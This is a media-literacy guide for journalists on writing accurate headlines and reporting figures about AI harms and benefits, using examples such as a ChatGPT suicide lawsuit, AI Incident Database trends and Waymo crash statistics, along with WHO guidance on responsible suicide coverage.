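Journalists often work from a lawsuit, a company's announcement or a database. The left column of this table lists invented but typical headlines that overstate the evidence.

| Typical headline | Headline the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT drove boy, 16, to suicide | Parents' lawsuit blames ChatGPT for 16-year-old's death; OpenAI denies responsibility |
| AI saves 520 lives a year | Fewer high-risk patients died with AI alerts and response nurses, hospital group finds |
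| AI harm soars by 50 percent a year | Database lists more AI incidents, partly because of media attention, editor says |

From the first rewrite, readers learn who is making the claim and that the other side disputes it. "Linked to ChatGPT" would be a weak substitute, because many readers will take it to mean "caused by ChatGPT". A reporter covering the case should ask for the full transcripts, the software version and the person's earlier history, and say which of these are missing.

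The World Health Organization advises journalists not to reduce a suicide to a single cause, which is also good advice for anyone weighing evidence about what caused a death. It also advises them not to describe the method, publish details of a suicide note, use sensational language or give the story undue prominence. Stories should include where readers can get help, and accounts of people who came through a crisis can also be useful. Journalists and database maintainers should be particularly careful with chatbot transcripts, because quoting a dangerous reply can pass the same information on to readers.

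Careless coverage of a suicide can lead to more suicides. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by 13 percent after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30 percent. They found no clear effect from general reporting on suicide, and most people whose deaths involve chatbots are not celebrities, but a widely covered case could have a similar effect to a celebrity's suicide.

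The second rewrite leaves out the 520 because explaining the number takes more words than fit in a headline. The story can give the estimate with its confidence interval and comparator, and should credit the nurses as well as the software.

The third comes from the magazine TIME, where Booth (2026) wrote in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports of AI-related incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The phrase "reports of" is accurate, and Booth quotes an editor of the database who said that part of the rise reflected more media scrutiny. A headline writer could easily omit both the phrase and the editor's explanation.

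Wider use of AI could also explain part of the rise. The total doesn't show differences between types of incident. Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports in a category that includes chatbot-related delusions rose.

### A checklist for any published figure

Anyone who publishes a figure for harm caused or prevented by AI should give seven facts with it, and write "unknown" for any that are missing. This table does this for Waymo's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes.

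| What to publish | Waymo's figure |
|---|---|
| Question | How many fewer injury crashes did Waymo's driverless cars have up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance? |
| Comparator | Average human drivers in the same areas, without freeways |
| Denominator | 271.3 million driverless miles |
| Design | Comparison with police records, adjusted for location and unreported crashes; no random assignment |
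| Interval | 79 to 85 percent fewer, allowing only for chance in Waymo's own count |
| Missing data | The true number of unreported human crashes; how many Waymo trips replaced human driving |
| Funder | Waymo, which also supplied the mileage and crash reports |
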